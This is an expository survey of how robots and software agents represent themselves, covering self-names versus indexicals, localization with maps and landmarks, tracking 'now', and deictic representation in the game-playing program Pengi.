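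Brody and colleagues had the robot keep a copy of the sound file it was sending to its loudspeaker and compare this with what the microphone picked up. They had rejected name-tags because a tag can be misplaced, misread or copied. In a test with four sentences, noise made the match imperfect even when the robot heard exactly what it had said. But "Hello, human. I'm very pleased to meet you" still matched its own recording significantly better than two quite different sentences did. A version with "cheesed" in place of "pleased" scored higher than the original. The robot can therefore use the method to recognise that it is the one talking, but not to check whether the words came out right.

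In a follow-up, *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016) let the robot use the comparison in its reasoning. Under one rule, the robot treats a sentence as a command only if it is not saying that sentence itself. They also wanted the robot to be able to tell whether it was driving itself or a person was moving it with a joystick. They expected this to be harder because the robot can compare one sound file with another, but a motor command and a camera image don't share a format.

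### A name or an indexical?

JP-B4's token is close to what Millikan calls an active self-name. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, she writes her own as "@RM". She might also have ordinary mental names for herself without realising that they stood for her, but only @RM is directly connected to her abilities to act.

Millikan denies that @RM is an indexical. Anyone who interprets an indexical has to find its referent from the context. If a postcard from Barcelona says "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you need the signature to learn that Alvin is the one leaving. But @RM never appears in anyone else's head, so Millikan doesn't have to check whose head it is in before she uses it.

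In the revised version of her paper, Millikan goes further and doubts that intentions usually represent the self. A bee's dance shows the direction of nectar from the hive, but no part of the dance stands for the hive, because bees never use it to give directions from anywhere else. For the same reason, an intention such as "to duck" can leave out the person who has it, and JP-B4's command to drive to the shop can leave out JP-B4.

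Echeverri, in *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, argues that the self-concept is an indexical after all, and that it follows a reflexive rule by which "I" in a thought stands for whoever is thinking it. In his main example, an angry teacher shouts "Please, leave the room!" Santiago looks round and sees Laura, who gets good grades, and Paul, the teacher's nephew. He thinks "He is talking to me" and decides to leave.

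Thoughts like Santiago's regularly lead to intentions that make sense for the person who has them, and Echeverri wants an explanation of this that is neither too general nor too specific. If a bus hits and kills Johnny, it is too general to say he died because an object hit him, since a pillow wouldn't have killed him, and too specific to say he died because a bus hit him at the speed of light, since a slower bus would have killed him too.

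By this standard an ordinary name explains too little, because Santiago might not realise the name is his. Echeverri thinks Millikan's direct connection to action explains too much, because Santiago could also think "He is talking to me" and stay to defy the teacher, or start to wonder when the bullying will stop. The reflexive rule allows for all these reactions. Defiance and self-pity both presuppose that the person Santiago has in mind is the one doing the thinking.

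Echeverri also answers the point that @RM always refers to the same person. He replies that many people share the concept "I", which refers to a different person in each of them, even though its reference never changes for any one thinker. He accepts that people may also have a name-like representation of themselves, a long-term store of facts such as their birthday and convictions.

The example of JP-B4 suggests a defence of Millikan. The token "JP-B4" is connected to the robot's controls but does not force any particular action. Programmers could add a rule that robots on guard duty ignore leaks, and JP-B4 would then store "JP-B4 is leaking oil" and stay at its post. The connection determines which robot any action will be directed at, while other rules determine whether the robot acts. Echeverri expects amendments to Millikan's view and objects that they would weaken a principle Millikan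 relies on elsewhere. According to this principle, a representation works because of its relation to what it represents. For example, a map of New York helps people get around New York, but a map of Paris would not.

This objection counts against Millikan's general theory of representation more than against the design of the robot. The reflexive rule also does not solve the designer's problem. Even if a programmer declared that every stored "I" stands for the robot that stores it, both versions of the repair program would still send JP-B4 to look for a robot called "I". Echeverri could reply that such a robot lacks the concept "I", but then having the concept would depend partly on the kind of connections Millikan describes.

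### A stored colour and a stamp of the feet

A robot can also work out which one it is every time it needs to know. Teller, in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, describes robots of different colours on a grid of squares. Mirrors on all sides let each robot see every robot, including itself. A message board shows one instruction at a time, such as "Red robot: move to B5", and each robot has to work out whether the instruction is for it.

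In Teller's first method, every robot has a register, a reserved place in memory, that contains the name of its colour. The robot takes two steps, reading the register and comparing the colour with the one in the instruction. The second method needs no stored name but takes three steps. The robot stamps its feet, finds the stamping robot in the mirrors and notes its colour, then compares that colour with the instruction.

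The real difference is larger, because stamping and searching the mirrors take far longer than reading a register. Every robot must also do this for every instruction, since none knows in advance which robot the instruction is for, so ten robots must make ten stamps per instruction. Teller says that only one robot moves at a time because the board shows only one instruction at a time. This prevents two robots from walking to their squares at once, but the robots would also have to take turns stamping. Otherwise, each would see several robots stamping and not know which to pick.

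Suppose someone paints the red robot blue. If it relies on its register, it ignores "Blue robot: move to B5", because the register still contains "red". If another robot has meanwhile become red, the repainted one also obeys instructions meant for that robot, until somebody corrects the register. A robot that stamps sees a blue robot stamping and responds correctly to the next message, as long as people use the colour as a description. If they keep calling the robot "red" out of habit, they are using the colour as a name, and only the register gives the right answer.

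A robot can also find its own location by stamping. Suppose the red robot gets an instruction from the board to go to the green robot's square. It sees the green robot at F11, stamps, and sees a red robot stamping at B5, so it works out that it must go six squares forward and four to the right. Teller points out that the red robot locates itself just as it would locate any other robot. But the method relies on one connection that the robot never observes, the wire that carries the stamp command to its own feet. If that wire ran to the green robot's feet, the red robot would conclude that it was green.

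### One switch for every action

Molyneux and Teller propose a design that needs only one test for all of an agent's actions. Their agent keeps a file on each thing it knows about, divided into beliefs and objectives. They label one file "Designated Agent" because "me" would assume what they want to explain. The agent's practical reasoning ends in an instruction for someone to do something. If that someone's file is linked to the Designated Agent file, the instruction goes through an internal channel and the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the agent broadcasts the instruction for others to follow.

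In the supermarket, Perry opens a file called "Messy Shopper" and gives it the goal of patching the leaky sugar bag. At this stage, he would send any instruction to the messy shopper on the public channel. Then he learns that the messy shopper is a man in a loud shirt whom he can see in a mirror, and he links the "Messy Shopper" file to his file on that man. To test whether the man is the Designated Agent, he sends himself the internal instruction to wave an arm. The man in the mirror waves, so Perry links the man's file to the Designated Agent file, and the instruction to patch the bag now goes to his own hands. The wave serves the same purpose as the stamp, but Perry needs it only once for each new description because the link remains.

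That one link changes both what Perry believes and what he is trying to do. Molyneux and Teller therefore hold that a belief counts as de se because of the way it triggers action. They reject the reverse explanation, that some beliefs trigger action because they are de se.

This is why Molyneux and Teller complain that Lewis leaves self-ascription unexplained. Lewis does add that self-ascribing a property means ascribing it to oneself under the relation of identity. They reply that an identity is informative only if it connects two independent ways of referring to a thing, as "Hesperus is Phosphorus" does, and that Lewis provides only one.

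They also consider whether their own account is just as empty, since saying that the agent obeys instructions to its Designated Agent sounds much like saying that de se beliefs are the ones that lead to action. They answer that their model also specifies how the file acquires links, how these links change the agent's objectives, and how perception could add information to the file. This answer is reasonable because an engineer could build the model and see where it fails. But they leave it to roboticists and psychologists to explain how the internal channel reaches the agent's own limbs.

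*Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (2026) proposes a robot whose self-token, "I", names its main coordinating program, which activates the programs for vision and movement. Such a robot would still need something like JP-B4's filing rules to store an oil leak from its body as a fact about "I".

### Why a description is not enough

Designers might instead give a robot a description that fits only that robot. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, use the example "the first type 17 robot constructed". In surroundings the designers know well, all the robot's goals could use this description. One goal might be that the first type 17 robot constructed should have a charged battery. But Ismael and Pollock call such designs "brittle". The robot would locate everything it saw relative to whatever fitted its built-in description.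 If it later found that nothing fitted the description, it would lose its grounds for all its judgements about where things were.

They conclude that a general-purpose agent, one that must cope with unpredictable surroundings, needs an "I" that refers to it without describing it. The agent needs this "I" to have goals about itself and to reason about what it can do. For example, to learn that eating relieves its hunger, it must be able to tell when it is the one eating.

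One of their example agents has no body in the usual sense. Its cameras are in the corners of a room, its electronics are on the ceiling, and its hands ride around the floor on electric carts. This agent cannot use the rule about the object at the origin, because its cameras do not show the room from where it is. But if it can sense its hands moving, it can learn which of the hands it sees are its own by noticing which ones move at the same time. It could still make plans spanning several days even if technicians replaced its hands every night.

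If the register of Teller's repainted robot contains a description, the robot is a small example of brittleness. But this argument does not favour Echeverri over Millikan. An active self-name doesn't describe its bearer either, so it would satisfy Ismael and Pollock just as well as an indexical would.

Ismael and Pollock also conclude that "I" could play its full role in reasoning without referring to anything. A robot with human-like reasoning would believe "I exist", and they think that belief would be false. This conflicts with the second of Anderson and Perlis's conditions, which requires the token to represent the robot. For a robot with an oil leak, the third condition is the one that matters in practice, because it requires the right body to arrive at the shop.

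### Who pays for the wiring

When JP-B4 acts, its wiring lets it make the conversion with almost no work. As with Robbie, the designers did the work beforehand, when they set up the coordinates, arranged for sensor readings to be recorded under the right token, and wrote the test. Whether they have to repeat any of this for the next robot depends on what the token is for.

Suppose the designers copy JP-B4's entire program into KQ-C5 unchanged. KQ-C5 will record its own leaks under "JP-B4", because the information comes from its own joint sensors and camera, and the test will correctly send it to the shop. But when a mechanic announces that JP-B4 is leaking oil, both robots will leave for repairs. Designers can set up an inner token once for a whole production line, because it can be the same in every robot, but they have to enter a public name separately for each robot and change it whenever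 people start calling the robot something else.

Designers can wire JP-B4 to file what it learns through sensors that monitor only its own body as information about itself. But JP-B4 must still work out which of the things it hears from others are about itself, because designers can't list in advance every description that will one day fit it. If it hears that the robot beside the loading door is leaking, it must check where it is, or wave an arm and watch the security monitor.

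Wiring can also make an error harder to notice. JP-B4 never checks whose elbow a reading comes from, so if a technician connected it to KQ-C5's elbow by mistake, it would record KQ-C5's elbow angle under its own name. Anderson and Perlis accept that self-knowledge with a physical basis can fail when wires get crossed. If JP-B4 received unlabeled perceptions from KQ-C5, it could conclude that it was seeing a tiger when only KQ-C5 was. Anderson and Perlis suggest that a robot could detect some faults by comparing its senses, for instance when a limb is not where its joint sensors indicate.

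The command to drive to the repair shop is a single line of the program. To carry it out, JP-B4 needs to know where it is and where the shop is, and its own position changes as soon as it starts to move.

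## A robot with a map and a clock

Suppose a workshop floor is a grid of numbered squares, and a robot stores the sentence "There is a wrench on square (6, 5)". To fetch the wrench, the robot has to send signals to its wheels and gripper, and those signals don't contain grid coordinates. *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (Lespérance and Levesque, 1990) develops a logic for stating exactly what a robot has to know before it can act in a case like this.

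Their robot, ROB, can move forward one square, turn 90 degrees left or right, sense whether there is an object on its own square and what shape it has, pick that object up, and put it down. ROB's action system accepts only these commands. Each is something like "send grasping signal to hand", which mentions neither a square nor a robot. There are no obstacles in ROB's world, ROB can stand over an object, and nothing moves unless ROB moves it.

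### What ROB has to know to pick something up

Lewis described a believer as locating himself among possible individuals at possible times. Lespérance and Levesque build this idea into their logic by treating each possibility as a triple:

possibility = (world, agent, time)

ROB knows something if it is true in every possibility that ROB can't rule out. The terms "self" and "now" refer to the agent and the time in a possibility, and "here" means the position of self. Ability is then a kind of knowledge:

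Can(action, goal) = the agent knows which basic action this is, and knows that if it does this action now, the goal will hold afterwards

Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe knows that dialling it would open the safe, but she can't open the safe because she doesn't know which turns to make. ROB can reach a goal by doing A and then B if doing A will leave it able to reach the goal by doing B. So it doesn't have to know every step in advance, as long as it will know the next one when it gets there.

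Suppose ROB is standing on square (6, 5), right over the wrench, and knows that its gripper is empty. Whether it can pick up the wrench depends on how it knows where the wrench is.

| What ROB knows | Can it pick something up? |
|---|---|
| There is an object on square (6, 5) | Not necessarily, since it may not know that it is on (6, 5) |
| There is an object where ROB is | Not necessarily, since it may not know that it is ROB |
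| There is an object here | Yes |

In the last case, ROB may not know its square's number or its own name. Moore's earlier theory of ability required an agent to know that a particular individual, who is in fact the agent, would reach the goal by doing the action. ROB meets that requirement in the middle row of the table but may still be unable to act, while in the bottom row it can act without meeting the requirement.

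The same holds for objects further away. If ROB knows that there is an object on the square directly in front of it, it can move forward and pick the object up. A robot that has only coordinates has to work out the relative position:

relative position = (object's position − own position), rotated to fit own orientation

If ROB is on (4, 2) and the wrench is on (6, 5), the difference is (2, 3), or two squares east and three north. When ROB faces north, the wrench is three squares ahead and two to the right. When it faces east, the wrench is two squares ahead and three to the left. This is the same subtraction the walker did, except that it also includes distances. If someone tells a robot that the wrench is "three ahead and two to the right", the robot needs neither its own coordinates nor a compass.

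ROB doesn't strictly need the relative position either. If it knows only that the wrench is somewhere in the next five squares ahead, it can keep stepping forward and sensing until it finds the wrench. Lespérance and Levesque conclude that an agent needs to know some procedure that will take it to the object. This makes it awkward to call "go to where the wrench is" an action, since the phrase names a result without specifying the movements. They suggest treating it as a goal that the robot may have some way to reach.

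### Joining the map to the floor

A map gives positions as coordinates, and ROB's sensor detects only what is on ROB's own square. To use the map, ROB needs a belief that connects the two, such as "here is (4, 2)". Lespérance and Levesque prove that it can get one by sensing if it happens to be standing on a landmark. Suppose the map shows only one star-shaped object in the building:

1. The only star-shaped object is on (4, 2). (from the map)
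2. There is a star-shaped object here. (from the sensor)
3. Here is (4, 2). (from 1 and 2)

Lingens could use the same kind of inference to work out where he is in the library. ROB can find its orientation in a similar way from two landmarks if it knows where they are relative to each other.

This conversion takes extra actions. Suppose the map also shows a cube on (4, 3), just north of the star. ROB starts on the star facing north, but doesn't know where it is or which way it faces. It learns both in three actions: sensing the star, moving forward and sensing the cube. It then needs six more to reach the wrench and pick it up, for a total of nine. If someone had told ROB the wrench's relative position at the start, it would have needed seven.

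The robot was lucky to be facing north. If it starts facing south, its first step takes it to an empty square. It can then turn round, go back over the star to the cube, and fetch the wrench from there, which takes 14 actions in total. A robot that knew the relative position would take eight.

These totals don't count reasoning. In this logic, ROB knows whatever is true in every possibility it can't rule out, so it immediately knows every consequence of its knowledge, including the result of the subtraction. A real processor has to do the arithmetic, but for one wrench that takes only a few additions and multiplications. The conversion takes much more work when the landmark isn't unique.

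### Two identical rooms

Many roboticists call it the kidnapped robot problem when a robot has a map but no estimate of its position. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the name only for a harder case, in which a robot has been tracking its position correctly and someone moves it without its sensors detecting the move. Besides finding its new position, that robot has to detect that its old estimate is badly wrong.

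Dudek, Romanik and Whitesides (1998), in *Localizing a Robot with Minimum Travel*, study a robot that doesn't know its starting point. It has a compass, moves without error, and measures the distance to every wall it can see. It first lists all the places on the map where it would see exactly what it sees now, then drives around to rule out all but one. Without the compass, it could never tell one corner of an empty square room from another.

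Suppose two identical rooms, A and B, open onto the same corridor. A's door is 4 metres from the corridor's west end, and B's is 12 metres from it. The robot is 3 metres inside one of the rooms, where it can't see the end of the corridor. Its list of possible positions has two entries, and more measurements from that spot won't shorten it. The robot drives to the doorway, measures 4 metres to the west end, and concludes that it started in A.

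The drive is 3 metres long. If the robot was going down the corridor anyway, the drive adds no distance to its trip. But suppose its destination is a charging plate 1 metre from where it started. The plate is on the map of A but not on the map of B, and it lies too flat on the floor for the robot's sensor to detect. The robot then drives 3 metres out, 3 metres back and 1 metre to the plate, for a total of 7 metres instead of 1.

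The robot in this example lacks an ordinary fact as well as a fact about itself, since an onlooker with the same map wouldn't know which room the robot was in either. Suppose there is a second robot in the matching spot in room B, and the map marks both robots by serial numbers that neither has ever read off its own casing. Each robot now knows where both robots are but not which one it is. The two triples it still considers possible have the same world and the same time, and differ only in the agent. Lewis's gods are in the same position, and either robot can find out which one it is by driving 3 metres to the door.

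### How far a lost robot may have to drive

When many places look alike, the robot has to choose where to look first. Dudek and colleagues prove that finding the plan with the shortest worst-case drive is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that works on every map would also yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, in which a player must identify an unknown object with as few yes-or-no tests as possible. They turn each puzzle into a staircase-shaped building with one step for every object. Each step has one side passage for every test, and the passage ends in a hook if the answer for that object is yes. A robot that starts on an unknown step has to choose which passages to check, just as the player has to choose which tests to run.

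They also give a strategy that a computer can work out quickly. The robot goes to the nearest point where looking around will rule out at least one place on its list, looks, returns to its starting point, and repeats this until one place is left. If k is the number of places on the list at the start, then

distance driven ≤ (k − 1) × d

Here d is the length of the shortest round trip on which a robot that already had the right answer could check it. The lost robot makes at most k − 1 trips, because each trip rules out at least one wrong place. No trip is longer than d. For each wrong place, the checking robot must pass a point that rules it out, and that point is at most d/2 from the start because the robot has to return. The lost robot chooses the nearest useful point, so it goes no further than d/2.

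With two identical rooms, k is 2 and d is 6 metres, so the lost robot drives no further than one checking an answer it already has. The bound grows with k. A building might have ten wings, so far apart that searching within one is always shorter than driving to another. In each wing, ten 20-metre corridors lead off a hall, and one corridor has an alcove at its far end. The alcove is in a different corridor in each wing. A robot that knows it is in wing seven can check this with one round trip of 40 metres. A lost robot may need nine such trips, or 360 metres. Dudek and colleagues use a building of this kind to prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller multiple of d.

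Koenig, Mudgal and Tovey (2004), in *An Approximation Algorithm for the Robot Localization Problem*, object to comparing a lost robot with one that knows where it is. They would compare its worst-case driving distance with that of the best plan for an equally lost robot. By this measure, the strategy is not at fault in the building with ten wings, because any plan might take 360 metres.

The strategy does much worse compared with the best plan if every wing has an eleventh corridor, 21 metres long, whose end is different in each wing. The best plan is then to drive down that corridor and look. But a robot that always goes to the nearest informative place will try the 20-metre corridors first and may still drive 360 metres. *Localization* (Tovey and Koenig, 2010) shows that the strategy can be extremely wasteful for this reason, although the total distance never grows much faster than the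 size of the map.

Koenig and colleagues avoid the trap by having their robot follow a route that is open in at least half of the places on its list. If the robot meets an unexpected wall, or sees something it wouldn't see in most of those places, it can rule out at least half the list. They choose the route so that the robot can also rule out half the list if nothing unexpected happens. A list of 1,000 places therefore takes at most ten rounds.

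*A Near-Tight Approximation Algorithm for the Robot Localization Problem* (Koenig, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009), the later version of this work, guarantees a drive within a factor of order log³ n of the shortest possible, where n is the size of the map. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can do much better than log² n on grid maps. For n = 1,000, the cube of the base-2 logarithm is close to 1,000, so the advance lies more in how slowly the guarantee weakens on very large maps than in how tight it is for one office.

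A robot with no sensors can sometimes work out where it is. If it keeps driving west, it will end up against a wall, and a series of moves may bring it to the same square from every possible start. *Targeted Drug Delivery* (2024) proves that deciding whether a given number of moves is enough to do this is NP-complete.

A real robot's sensors are noisy, and people walk in front of them. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, 2026) describes a system that takes 16 distance measurements and finds every position and heading on the map that fits them. It requires only 70 or 80 per cent of the measurements to fit, because a person or a moved chair may account for the rest. It then drops the candidates that don't fit the robot's record of its own movement.

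Bilevich and colleagues put a robot down in ten places at each of three sites and let it creep forward until it had settled on one position. It succeeded every time, always taking less than a second in a 20-square-metre laboratory and averaging 12.3 seconds in an apartment and 15.7 seconds on a 600-square-metre office floor. A widely used program, nav2-amcl, succeeded in seven of the ten laboratory placements, two in the apartment and none on the office floor, and took nearly a minute on average when it succeeded. Bilevich and colleagues' method searches the whole map again at every update, so the robot doesn't have to detect that someone has moved it. The robot can still lose its place for a while in a crowd, and it can't tell two symmetrical places apart until it moves.

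### Keeping up with the clock

A parked robot's belief about where it is can stay true for hours, but its belief about what time it is goes out of date even if the robot does nothing. The computer scientist Haythem Ismail discusses this problem in *Now*, using an example from Ismail and Shapiro's *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*. An agent has decided to leave the building whenever the fire alarm sounds. It believes that the alarm is sounding at 12:00 but, like Perry's professor, it won't leave until it realises that the time is now 12:00.

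If the robot stores "The alarm is sounding now", that sentence may be false a moment later, so the robot has to replace it with something like "The alarm was sounding at 12:00". If it has a thousand beliefs of this kind and its clock ticks ten times a second, it has to rewrite ten thousand sentences a second. It must also leave some sentences containing "now" unchanged. Ismail compares these to a note on an office door that reads "I am not in now", where "now" means whenever someone reads it. A robot's plan to "cross the road if the walk light is on now" works the same way, and replacing "now" with "at 12:00" would ruin it.

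Ismail reports a remedy that Lespérance and Levesque proposed in a later paper. The robot gives the present moment a name, such as t7, and uses that name in all its beliefs about what is happening. It also holds the belief "t7 is now", which is the only one that changes at the next tick. Ismail objects that ordinary reasoning about equality would create more beliefs that need updating. The robot could infer "The alarm is sounding now" from "The alarm is sounding at t7" and "t7 is now", and store it, so the designer has to block such inferences. He also finds it odd that an agent should keep erasing a belief about the time and have no memory of having held it. This second objection has some force against a model of human thought, but a robot may work just as well without that memory.

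In active logic, a robot keeps track of time by counting its own steps of reasoning. When it draws its next round of conclusions, the sentence Now(7) becomes Now(8). *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests thinking of a step as about a tenth of a second. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) introduced the method under the name "step logic".

The counter matters because thinking takes time. In an example from *Step logics*, a train is approaching Nell, and an agent that spends hours planning how to save her will finish too late. ROB's logic can't represent this mistake, because ROB draws all its conclusions instantly. An agent with a step counter can notice how long it has been thinking and stop.

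Ismail's main objection to active logic is that it numbers time steps with whole numbers, which leave no room for an event between two consecutive steps. Suppose the robot recorded the lights going out at step 40 and a door closing at step 41. If someone later tells it that a cup fell in between, it has no number for the time of the fall. He also knows of no work in active logic that deals with the "now" in the note on the door.

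Ismail's own proposal takes "now" out of the robot's beliefs. The robot's upper layer handles knowledge and reasoning, and every belief there about a changing situation carries a time name such as t7. The lower layer handles perception and movement, and has a variable, NOW, that contains the name of the present moment. A standing instruction such as "Whenever the alarm is sounding, leave" makes the robot check whether it believes the alarm is sounding at the time named in NOW. When the robot acts, NOW changes to a new name, and the upper layer records the action and the order of the times, never having to delete anything.

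| Remedy | What changes as time passes | What the designer still has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| One updated assertion | "t7 is now" becomes "t8 is now" | Inferences that copy "now" into other beliefs |
| Active logic | Now(7) becomes Now(8) | Events that fall between two steps |
| Ismail's layers | The variable NOW goes from t7 to t8 | A growing pile of records |

All three replace thousands of changes with one or a few. The layered design has an advantage over the updated assertion because the robot's reasoning can't access the variable, so there is nothing to block. The records still accumulate. In Ismail's rules, each basic action adds three sentences, one for the action and two for the order of the times, so a robot that acts once a second for eight hours would add 86,400 sentences.

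None of the three remedies determines which of the robot's beliefs are still true after the tick. If the robot heard the alarm at t7 and the time is now t8, it has to work out or check whether the alarm is still sounding. Ismail sets aside this difficulty, known as the frame problem, as a separate matter, but notes that his system needs a solution to it. His claim that keeping up with time requires no heavy computation therefore applies only to updating "now". A robot with a thousand beliefs about its surroundings may well need more computation to decide which of them are no longer true.

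### An "I" that stays the same

Ismail thinks that an agent's other indexicals reduce to "I" and "now". "Here" is the place where I am now, "you" is the person I am addressing now, and "today" is the day that contains now. He then argues that the inner "I" isn't an indexical at all. Kaplan's rule for the spoken word gives a different person for each speaker. But nobody else can use an agent's private language of thought, so within that language the rule always gives the same result:

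"I", thought at 12:00 → this agent

"I", thought at 12:01 → this agent

"now", thought at 12:00 → 12:00

"now", thought at 12:01 → 12:01

The inner "I" is therefore a constant, which Ismail describes as "psychologically marked for action". It is much like Millikan's active self-name. *Temporal indexicals are essential* (Morgan 2018) relies on a similar contrast in its argument about Perry's professor. Echeverri's objection to Millikan would apply to Ismail too, but both sides accept that the reference of "I" doesn't change while the robot runs.

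Ismail runs Perry's supermarket story through his system to show the two working together. The shopper has the standing instruction "Whenever I am messy, fix it". At 12:01 he learns that the author of "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" is making a mess, and he does nothing. At 12:02 he learns that he is that author. If the mess has persisted, he now believes that he is messy at the time named in NOW, and he fixes it. He doesn't need to relearn that he is the author, but he needs to keep checking whether he is still making a mess.

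The same division applies to the other facts a robot knows about itself. It can connect its serial number or the length of its arm to "I" once, and use the connection until someone replaces the part. Its position, heading, battery level and what it is holding depend on "now" as well, so it has to keep updating them. How often it must update them depends on how fast they change and how exact they need to be. A robot that drives at half a metre per second and needs to know its position to within 5 centimetres can rely on an old position for only a tenth of a second.

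A robot can track its position between looks at its surroundings by adding each movement to its last known position, much as active logic adds one to its step counter. Both methods fail if something happens while the robot isn't counting. Koenig and colleagues mention that people often switch robots off and move them for maintenance. If a robot is switched off at step 5,000 and restarted the next morning, its counter will read 5,001. It then needs to read a clock to find out the time, just as it needs to look for a landmark to find out where it is. It doesn't have to find out again which robot "I" refers to, because its commands still go to the same wheels.

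## Game-playing agents: relative descriptions and identity numbers

ROB can pick up a wrench that is "here" without knowing its own name or the number of its square. In *Pengi*, Philip Agre and David Chapman (1987) introduced their program, which plays a whole video game, Pengo, in a similar way. Pengo is set in a maze of ice blocks that the player sees from above. Under the rules that Spector quotes in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin with a joystick, and bees chase it and kill it if they get close enough. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills any bee it hits.

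### The bee I am attacking

Pengi, the game-playing program in Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), picks things out by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing, as "the-bee-I-am-attacking" or "the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking". Agre calls this deictic representation, and calls the things it picks out entities. By Agre's account, a conventional program would instead give every object a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, keep a record of where each one was, and work out its moves from that record.

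If a block is immediately to the penguin's right and a bee is further along the same row, both kinds of program should kick the block.

| Stage | With objective names | With entities |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Update the positions of PENGUIN, BEE-34, BEE-35, ICE-CUBE-61 and everything else | Keep a visual marker on the-bee-I-am-attacking |
| Testing | Search for a bee and a block that are in line with PENGUIN | Check that the block next to me is in line with that bee and the way is clear |
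| Deciding | PENGUIN should kick ICE-CUBE-61 at BEE-34 | Kick |
| Acting | Subtract PENGUIN's position from the block's to get a direction, then kick | Kick in the direction I am headed in |

With six bees and fifty blocks, a program that tried every pair would test 300 combinations. It would also need variables, because a rule about BEE-34 would not apply to BEE-35. Pengi can use the same circuit for both bees because it represents whichever one it is chasing as the-bee-I-am-attacking.

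The "I" in these labels is for human readers. Agre points out that it refers to the penguin, and that Pengi need not contain a variable called "the-direction-I-am-headed-in". But Pengi has to find the penguin on the screen, because it plays from outside the maze. This is easy while there is only one penguin. If a second player added another penguin, Pengi would need some way to tell which one its joystick moved, much as Teller's robots tell which body is theirs by stamping their feet.

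Pengi's best trick is to kick the same block twice. When no block is in line with a bee, it kicks one so that it slides up against another and stops in line with the bee. Then it walks round behind the first block and kicks it at the bee. Pengi makes the second kick because it now sees a penguin, a block and a bee in a row with nothing in the way, whereas a conventional program would make it because it was the next step in a plan. If another bee knocks the block aside after the first kick, Pengi no longer sees that row and does something else.

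### What the entities cost

Pengi needs less record-keeping but has to look repeatedly. To find out where a sliding block will stop, it starts from the marker on that block, moves along the direction of travel and places a second marker on the first thing it meets. Agre and Chapman wrote all these visual routines by hand, so they did much of the conversion work while programming and had to know in advance which relations would matter in the game.

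An entity can also stand for only one thing at a time. In Agre's example, a person can have only one "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from". He argues that this is rarely a problem, since someone with a body can deal with only a few things at once. He accepts that a harder game might force Pengi to consult a plan, and that other activities would require it to remember more.

Some critics asked whether an entity was just a variable under another name. Agre replies that a variable links two things inside a machine, whereas an entity links the agent to something in the world. The difference would matter in a game where one bee carried a key. A program that gave each bee a name could lose sight of BEE-34 and look for it again later. Pengi would have no record of which bee it had been chasing, so it would need a new entity, such as "the-bee-with-the-key", and a way to recognise it.

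Doing without variables can make a program simpler, but it can also make it larger. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* describes this problem in a related design, where separate modules propose actions and pass no variables to one another. An action such as "move to" can have so many different consequences that the design needs a prohibitive number of modules.

A relative description is also awkward when instructions come from someone else. Chapman's later program Sonja, described in *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990), controls a warrior in a dungeon and takes advice from a person. In one scene, one amulet is beside the warrior and two are in a nearby room, and the adviser says, "Go in and get the amulet." Sonja has to search the scene, rule out the amulet beside the warrior because getting it wouldn't require going into the room, and choose between the other two. Sonja plays a competent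 beginner's game without advice, so it needs this extra search only to work out which amulet the adviser means.

### When different situations look the same

Pengi treats BEE-34 and BEE-35 alike because the right response to both is the same. An agent gets into trouble when it can't tell two situations apart and they need different responses. This is perceptual aliasing. If o(s) is what the agent observes in situation s, and the agent chooses its action from its present observation alone, then

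o(s₁) = o(s₂) → same choice in s₁ and s₂

Suppose an agent has to find a green block but sees only the block it is looking at, which is a red one on top of a pile. If there is a green block underneath, the agent should lift the red one off. If there is only the table, it should look elsewhere. Its observation is "red block" either way. Dudek's robot had the same difficulty in two identical rooms, but it could keep a list of possible positions, which an agent that reacts only to what is in front of it cannot do.

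Memory can help. If the agent has just looked up from the green block, it knows what is under the red one. But remembering past steps greatly increases the number of cases it has to learn. With 10 possible observations and 6 possible actions, an agent that also remembers its last two observations and actions has 10 × 60 × 60, or 36,000, possible histories.

Sarah Finney, Natalia Gardiol, Leslie Kaelbling and Tim Oates tested how well an agent could learn with such a format in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2002). Their agent worked in a simulated world of coloured blocks and had to pick up a green block after clearing away whatever was on top of it. One version of the agent had a conventional description that covered every block. Two others had deictic descriptions, built around markers that the agent could move from block to block. The narrower one mainly described the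 block in focus, and the wider one also described the other marked block. Finney and colleagues trained the agent with a neural network and with a method that grows a decision tree.

In these experiments, deictic descriptions made learning worse, even though they are short and should let an agent apply what it learns about one block to others. Aliasing is one likely reason. Another is that moving a marker is itself an action, so the agent has to make more correct choices before it gets any reward. If two extra choices each have six options and only one is right, an agent acting at random will get both right once in 36 attempts on average.

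The experiments show that Pengi's success depended partly on its programmers, who had already decided where it should look. An agent that has to learn where to look has a harder task. The experiments used a small blocks world and the learning methods of 2002, so they don't show that every deictic learner will do badly.

### Each car in its own coordinates

Research on self-driving cars offers a more recent test of relative descriptions. A car's computer uses a network to predict where the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go, and engineers use similar networks to control the simulated traffic in which they test new software. Both kinds of network need a description of where everyone is.

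A scene-centred encoding puts all positions in one set of coordinates. *Scene Transformer* (2021), for example, centres the scene on the self-driving car for one of its datasets. An agent-centred encoding describes the scene again for each road user, with that road user at the origin. A pairwise-relative encoding describes each car or stretch of lane once, in its own coordinates, and separately gives the network each item's position relative to every other item.

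With scene-centred coordinates, one situation can look like many, which is the opposite problem to aliasing. A car turning left from a northbound lane has different coordinates from one making the same turn from an eastbound lane, and the network has to learn from examples that the two are alike. Predictions usually start from each car's own position, so a scene-centred network must also learn to convert to that car's coordinates, as *SceneMotion* (2024) points out. An agent-centred program does this conversion with a subtraction and a rotation before the data reaches the network.

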